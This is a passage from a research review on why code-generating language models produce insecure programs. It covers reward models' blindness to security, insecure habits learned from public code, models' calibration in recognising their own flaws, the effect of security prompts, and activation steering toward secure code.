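| Model C | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 67% |
| Model D | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 56% |

The raters had no opinion about SQL in either case. Model C's code became more secure because its explained answers happened to be the more secure ones, and Model D's became less secure for the opposite reason. A preference for input checks would probably improve security, while a preference for short, simple code could lead a model to remove a check that looks unnecessary.

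The same reasoning applies to harmlessness data. When a rater prefers a refusal to an answer that helps a thief, the model doesn't learn from that choice how to build a database query for a legitimate user. Harmlessness training can only affect the query by strengthening or weakening some other habit.

### Whether raters and reward models notice security

Raters may prefer code with few vulnerabilities, as *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes people do, but that preference is of little use if they can't recognise secure code.

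In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked 18 software developers to compare the security of 207 pairs of Python programs. Each pair contained a program with a flaw from Meta's CyberSecEval and GPT-4o's repaired version. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority rated the two programs equally secure in 73.9% of cases. A tie scored half a point, so the overall accuracy of 59.7% implies that the developers chose the secure program in about 47 pairs and the insecure one in about 7. The developers reported high or very high confidence in all their security judgements.

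Some of those ties may have been correct, because Meta's rules flag risky practices that can be harmless in context. The developers were right in most pairs where they saw a difference. If they had broken every tie at random, the secure program would have won 59.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.39. In the example above, that reward alone would raise the secure share from 60% to 69%, so even a weak preference for security can matter if it remains in the data. But these developers were judging security specifically, and someone picking the more useful answer may pay less attention to it.

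Language models did much better on the same pairs when the prompt named security as the criterion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the secure program in 98.1% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 99.0%. Developers who use models as raters could therefore get much more reliable judgements of security than ordinary programmers would give, provided the prompt asks about security. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues also trained smaller models to compare code. Removing the criterion from the prompt lowered accuracy on security from 95.2% to 82.6% in one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% in another. These models still favoured secure code when the prompt didn't mention security, but they had been trained on pairs in which one program improved on the other.

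Paul and colleagues tested dozens of existing reward models on code in eight languages. The best, Athene-RM-70B, scored the secure program higher in 78.3% of pairs, while its accuracy on functional correctness was 87.7%. Several others were close to 50% on security, about what guessing would produce. Paul and colleagues call current reward models largely unusable for judging qualities such as security.

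A score of 78.3% is well above chance, but it doesn't prove that the model detects vulnerabilities. Most of the secure programs were repairs people had made to real projects, and repaired programs may be longer or more careful in other ways. A reward model that gives higher scores to careful-looking code could therefore prefer the repair without detecting the flaw. In a related experiment, training a reward model only on functional correctness also improved its judgement of other qualities. Paul and colleagues attribute this to code changes that often improve correctness and other qualities together.

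The premise that rewards give security no weight is probably false for the better reward models. A weaker version, that the weight is small and unreliable unless someone adds security to the data, fits the evidence well. Paul and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 350,000 code comparisons, with security as one of five criteria, and it chose the secure program 94.6% of the time. They say that the usual tuning data rarely includes comparisons on such criteria. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* likewise associates human preference data for code with readability, clarity and idiomatic style, and lists rewards for security separately.

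Developers don't always use a reward model for code. According to Paul and colleagues, they mostly run the program against tests and reward the model when the program passes. Both versions of the shop's function pass a test with ordinary names, so they earn the same reward. They would also earn the same reward under Reflection AI's safety rule.

Adding a security term to the reward helps only if the term varies between programs. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the reward is

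$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

where the first term measures the share of functional tests passed and the second falls when Bandit finds insecure patterns. Bandit found nothing in any program in the pilot evaluation, so every program received the full 0.4 for security. A constant like that cancels out when training compares one program with another. If Bandit overlooks a flaw, this reward can't discourage it.

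### Insecure habits from public code

A simpler explanation for the flaws is that models imitate the code they learned from. Blain and Noiseux (2026) argue for this in *Broken by Default*, after testing seven models on 500 security-sensitive prompts. Their tool found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 67% for memory allocation, but only 25% for cryptography.

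In a typical example, every model wrote C code that reserves memory for *n* numbers without first checking the size of *n*:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic and wraps round to 4. The program then reserves room for one number and may write more than a billion. Blain and Noiseux used a solver called Z3 to find such values, which proves mathematically that the overflow can happen under the stated assumptions. They point out that most C code on the internet doesn't check for this overflow, so models have probably learned to leave the check out.

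The 55.8% figure depends on those assumptions. On a 64-bit computer, the product is normally 64 bits wide, so a 32-bit *n* can't make it wrap. An attacker must also be able to choose *n*. Blain and Noiseux produced real faults from six of seven selected findings, but they founded the company behind the detection tool, so testing the same programs with another tool would be useful.

Models can learn to write flawed code from public code. Preference training can't be the original source of flaws that base models already produce, and about 41% of the scored programs from the untuned models in the SafeCoder experiment were insecure. But a reward that doesn't account for security can explain why later training leaves many of these flaws in place. SafeCoder's gain of 26 points from training on security examples shows that the flaws are not permanent.

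*SecCodePRM* offers another hint that the training signal matters. Its reward model, trained to judge security, chose among 20 programs that a language model had written for each CWEval task. The chosen programs were more likely to both work and pass the security test than those the language model gave the highest probability. For some tasks, then, the language model could write a secure program but ranked another program higher. Training with a better reward could make the secure program more likely, although it would help less on tasks where none of the 20 programs was secure.

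A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train two copies of one base model on the same pairs of coding answers, but tell raters to consider security for only one copy. If that copy's working programs had fewer flaws than the other's, the lack of a reward for security would be part of the problem. If both copies kept the base model's flaws, especially those common in public code, habits learned from that code would be the better explanation.

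### Recognising flaws after writing them

Several studies suggest that models can often recognize that their code is insecure, at least when asked. Without that ability, a better reward would do little to improve the code's security. Vasiliauskas took 47 flawed snippets from the CWE catalogue, had each of the five models rename the variables so that it couldn't rely on memory, and asked whether the code contained any weaknesses. The models flagged almost every snippet, except that StarCoder2 failed to answer the question in 23 cases.

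All 47 snippets in this test were flawed, with no secure code as a control, so a model that flagged every snippet would get a perfect score. Vasiliauskas checked the explanations by hand and found them plausible, which makes blind guessing less likely. Alignment made no clear difference to detection or to the code the models wrote.

In a similar test, Blain and Noiseux gave 89 programs with proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to apply it when writing code, and suggest that training for security review doesn't reliably transfer to writing. But this test also included no clean programs and didn't compare models with different training.

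The program pairs from Liu, Nguyen and colleagues are better evidence of whether models can recognise insecure code, because a model must choose the more secure program in each pair and can't score well by calling every program insecure. Several large models chose correctly more than 97% of the time. This was an easy test, since the programs were short and had the kinds of flaws that analysers can find. Gemma was right far less often on the harder diagnosis tasks from Li, Qiu and colleagues.

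Models are also too confident about their own programs. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had three models write 12,000 programs each for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. They then asked each model for the probability that its program was secure and checked the answer with attack tests. Their main measure, the expected calibration error, sorts the *N* programs into groups *B*ᵢ by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the results:

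$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

Here conf is the average confidence in a group and acc is the share of its programs that were secure. A model that is always certain but right only 20% of the time has an error of 0.8. The average confidence in the table is the reported overconfidence plus the secure share. The last column gives the share of all programs that failed even though the model had given them at least an 80% chance of being secure.

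| Model | Average confidence | Working and secure | Calibration error | Confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | about 60% | 14% | 0.46 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 40% | 17% | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | about 47% | 6% | 0.41 | 38.3% |

On average, the models expressed a good deal of doubt, but not nearly enough. Part of the gap comes from the question, which required the models to assume that the program worked, while the scoring counted every broken program as insecure. A model could be right that its code had no security flaw and still lose points because the code failed a functional test. When Siddiq and colleagues compared confidence in security with confidence in function, the models were confident but wrong about security less often, in 16.9%, 9.6% and 9.0% of cases.

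These rates rose to between 70% and 83% when the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects with many files. Repairing code is a different task from writing a short function, so the size of the project may not explain the whole increase. Siddiq and colleagues also asked the models to fix short programs that the models had rated as probably insecure. The repairs brought only limited improvement and often broke working programs. The models seldom fixed flaws that required replacing an unsafe function, so a model that recognizes a program may be insecure can still fail to repair it.

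A model may also be able to prevent a flaw once the type of flaw has been identified. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) found in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* that 29.2% of the working programs that four open-weight models wrote for CWEval failed the security test. On a JavaScript task that tests for response splitting in a web header, Qwen3-Coder-30B left out the check for line breaks in all five attempts.

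The same model did check for line breaks when its prompt included descriptions of relevant weaknesses from the CWE catalogue. But in four of five attempts it also rejected valid values, such as a list of two preferred languages, and failed the functional test. Al Mamun and Uddin then added tests and a limited number of repairs, in a system called SecGent, and four of five attempts both worked and were secure.

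SecGent finds the relevant weakness by first having a language model generate an insecure way of doing the task. This put the correct weakness among the top five catalogue entries for 89.1% of tasks, compared with 47.1% when the search used only the task description. Language models can evidently supply much of the missing security knowledge if a system prompts them for it at the right moment.

### How much a request for secure code helps

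The simplest way to ask a model for secure code is to add a sentence to the prompt. Blain and Noiseux gave five models 50 tasks with and without an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. With the instruction, the average vulnerability rate fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer vulnerable programs out of 250, which chance could explain. Mistral Large improved by 12 points and GPT-4o by eight, while Llama 3.3 70B got worse by two points, or one program. Results for memory allocation hardly changed.

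The results were better in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tested newer models as coding agents on 450 tasks. One sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" raised the share of tasks with working and secure code by 15 to 21 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained less. The share of tasks with working code barely changed.

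Even with the reminder, the code for most tasks was still insecure. The three models that improved scored about 50% on flaws in loading stored data, handling file paths and managing memory. They still scored near the bottom on information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold, and on server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses. To avoid these flaws, a model has to work out which data are private or which addresses should be blocked, and a general reminder doesn't include that information.

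Earlier studies disagree in much the same way. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a reduction of up to 56% for GPT-4o from a short security instruction. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a study of five models and four programming languages in which prompting changed the types of weaknesses but did not significantly reduce the number of weaknesses. It also reports that a general reminder on BaxBench helped reasoning models but not others. That could explain part of the difference between the newer agents and the older chat models that Blain and Noiseux tested, since a reasoning model can consider possible attacks before writing the code.

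The source of the flaw probably matters too. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini with a stored note that the user preferred some insecure practice. It used only tasks on which the models wrote vulnerable code with the note but not without it. Adding a security requirement lowered the vulnerability rate. The models could already write secure code for these tasks, so the requirement only had to outweigh the note, not a habit learned from millions of C programs.

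Some apparent gains come from code that no longer works. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, put a comment about security at the start of unfinished programs and had models complete them. In the table, the security rate is the share of distinct programs that compiled and that the analysers passed, whether or not they did their job:

| Model and prompt | Working | Security rate | Working and secure |
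|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no comment | 75.9% | 65.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, security comment | 66.6% | 70.7% | 46.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B, no comment | 73.0% | 61.3% | 45.5% |
| StarCoder2 7B, security comment | 19.6% | 81.7% | 13.7% |

The comment raised both models' security rates but made them less likely to write a program that worked and was secure. Wendlinger and colleagues found that the completions often consisted only of comments.

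The comment did help somewhat when a model could try many times. On CWEval, it lowered CodeLlama-7B's chance of writing a working and secure program on the first attempt from 19.0% to 13.1%, but raised its chance of writing at least one such program in ten attempts from 38.9% to 51.0%. With the comment, CodeLlama wrote more programs that were broken or insecure, but it also found secure solutions to tasks it otherwise missed.

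More specific help tends to work better, although naming the weakness isn't always enough. In *SecureForge* (2026), a general security prompt and one with information about the weakness both reduced flaws less than automatically optimised prompts did. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives the model an analysis of the task's risks, and reports that such guidance is less reliable when the model can't turn it into a safe program.

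### An internal direction for secure code

Wendlinger and colleagues also looked for security knowledge inside the models. They showed each model two snippets that did the same job, one secure and one insecure, labelled (A) and (B) in random order. They then recorded the model's internal activity with each label as its answer. The average difference over *n* pairs gives a direction for security:

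$$v_{\text{sec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^{\text{secure}} - a_i^{\text{insecure}}\big)$$

where *a* is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one layer of the model. About 50 pairs were enough to find a stable direction. In one example, activity pointed towards the secure end for safe password-hashing code and towards the insecure end for a version that used MD5, an outdated method.

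Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while generating them. The recordings show that secure and insecure code produce different activity, but a model might not use that difference when it chooses the next token. To find out, the researchers added the direction to the activity while the model wrote:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha\, v_{\text{sec}}$$

With α = 1 this pushes the model towards secure code, and with α = −1 it pushes the model away. These are the shares of programs that worked and were secure on 91 tasks in C, C++ and Python:

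| Model | Pushed away | Unchanged | Pushed towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

All six models improved by between 0.9 and 7.5 points when pushed towards security. The best evidence that the direction affects security comes from Mistral and DeepSeek, which also did clearly worse when pushed the other way. The share of DeepSeek's working programs that were secure rose from 60.0% to 65.0%.

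Llama 3.1's gain of 3.2 points is less convincing. More of its programs worked (78.8%, up from 75.9%), but the secure share of those programs barely changed, from 61.5% to 61.9%. Its score also didn't fall when the researchers pushed it away from security.

If the directions for security and refusal overlapped strongly, harmlessness training might strengthen both. Wendlinger and colleagues ask how security relates to refusal, and they plot the security directions for Llama 3.1 alongside directions that earlier work found for other behaviours. The security directions cluster far from the rest. This is evidence against a strong overlap, but the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can hide a partial overlap.

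A more exact measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Security directions from different programming languages had similarities of 0.58 to 0.95. Wendlinger and colleagues give figures for hallucination (making things up), which range from −0.13 to −0.31, but not for refusal or any other behaviour outside coding. Their steering tests measured only the code, so they don't show whether steering a model towards security makes it refuse more often, or whether removing its refusals weakens the security direction.
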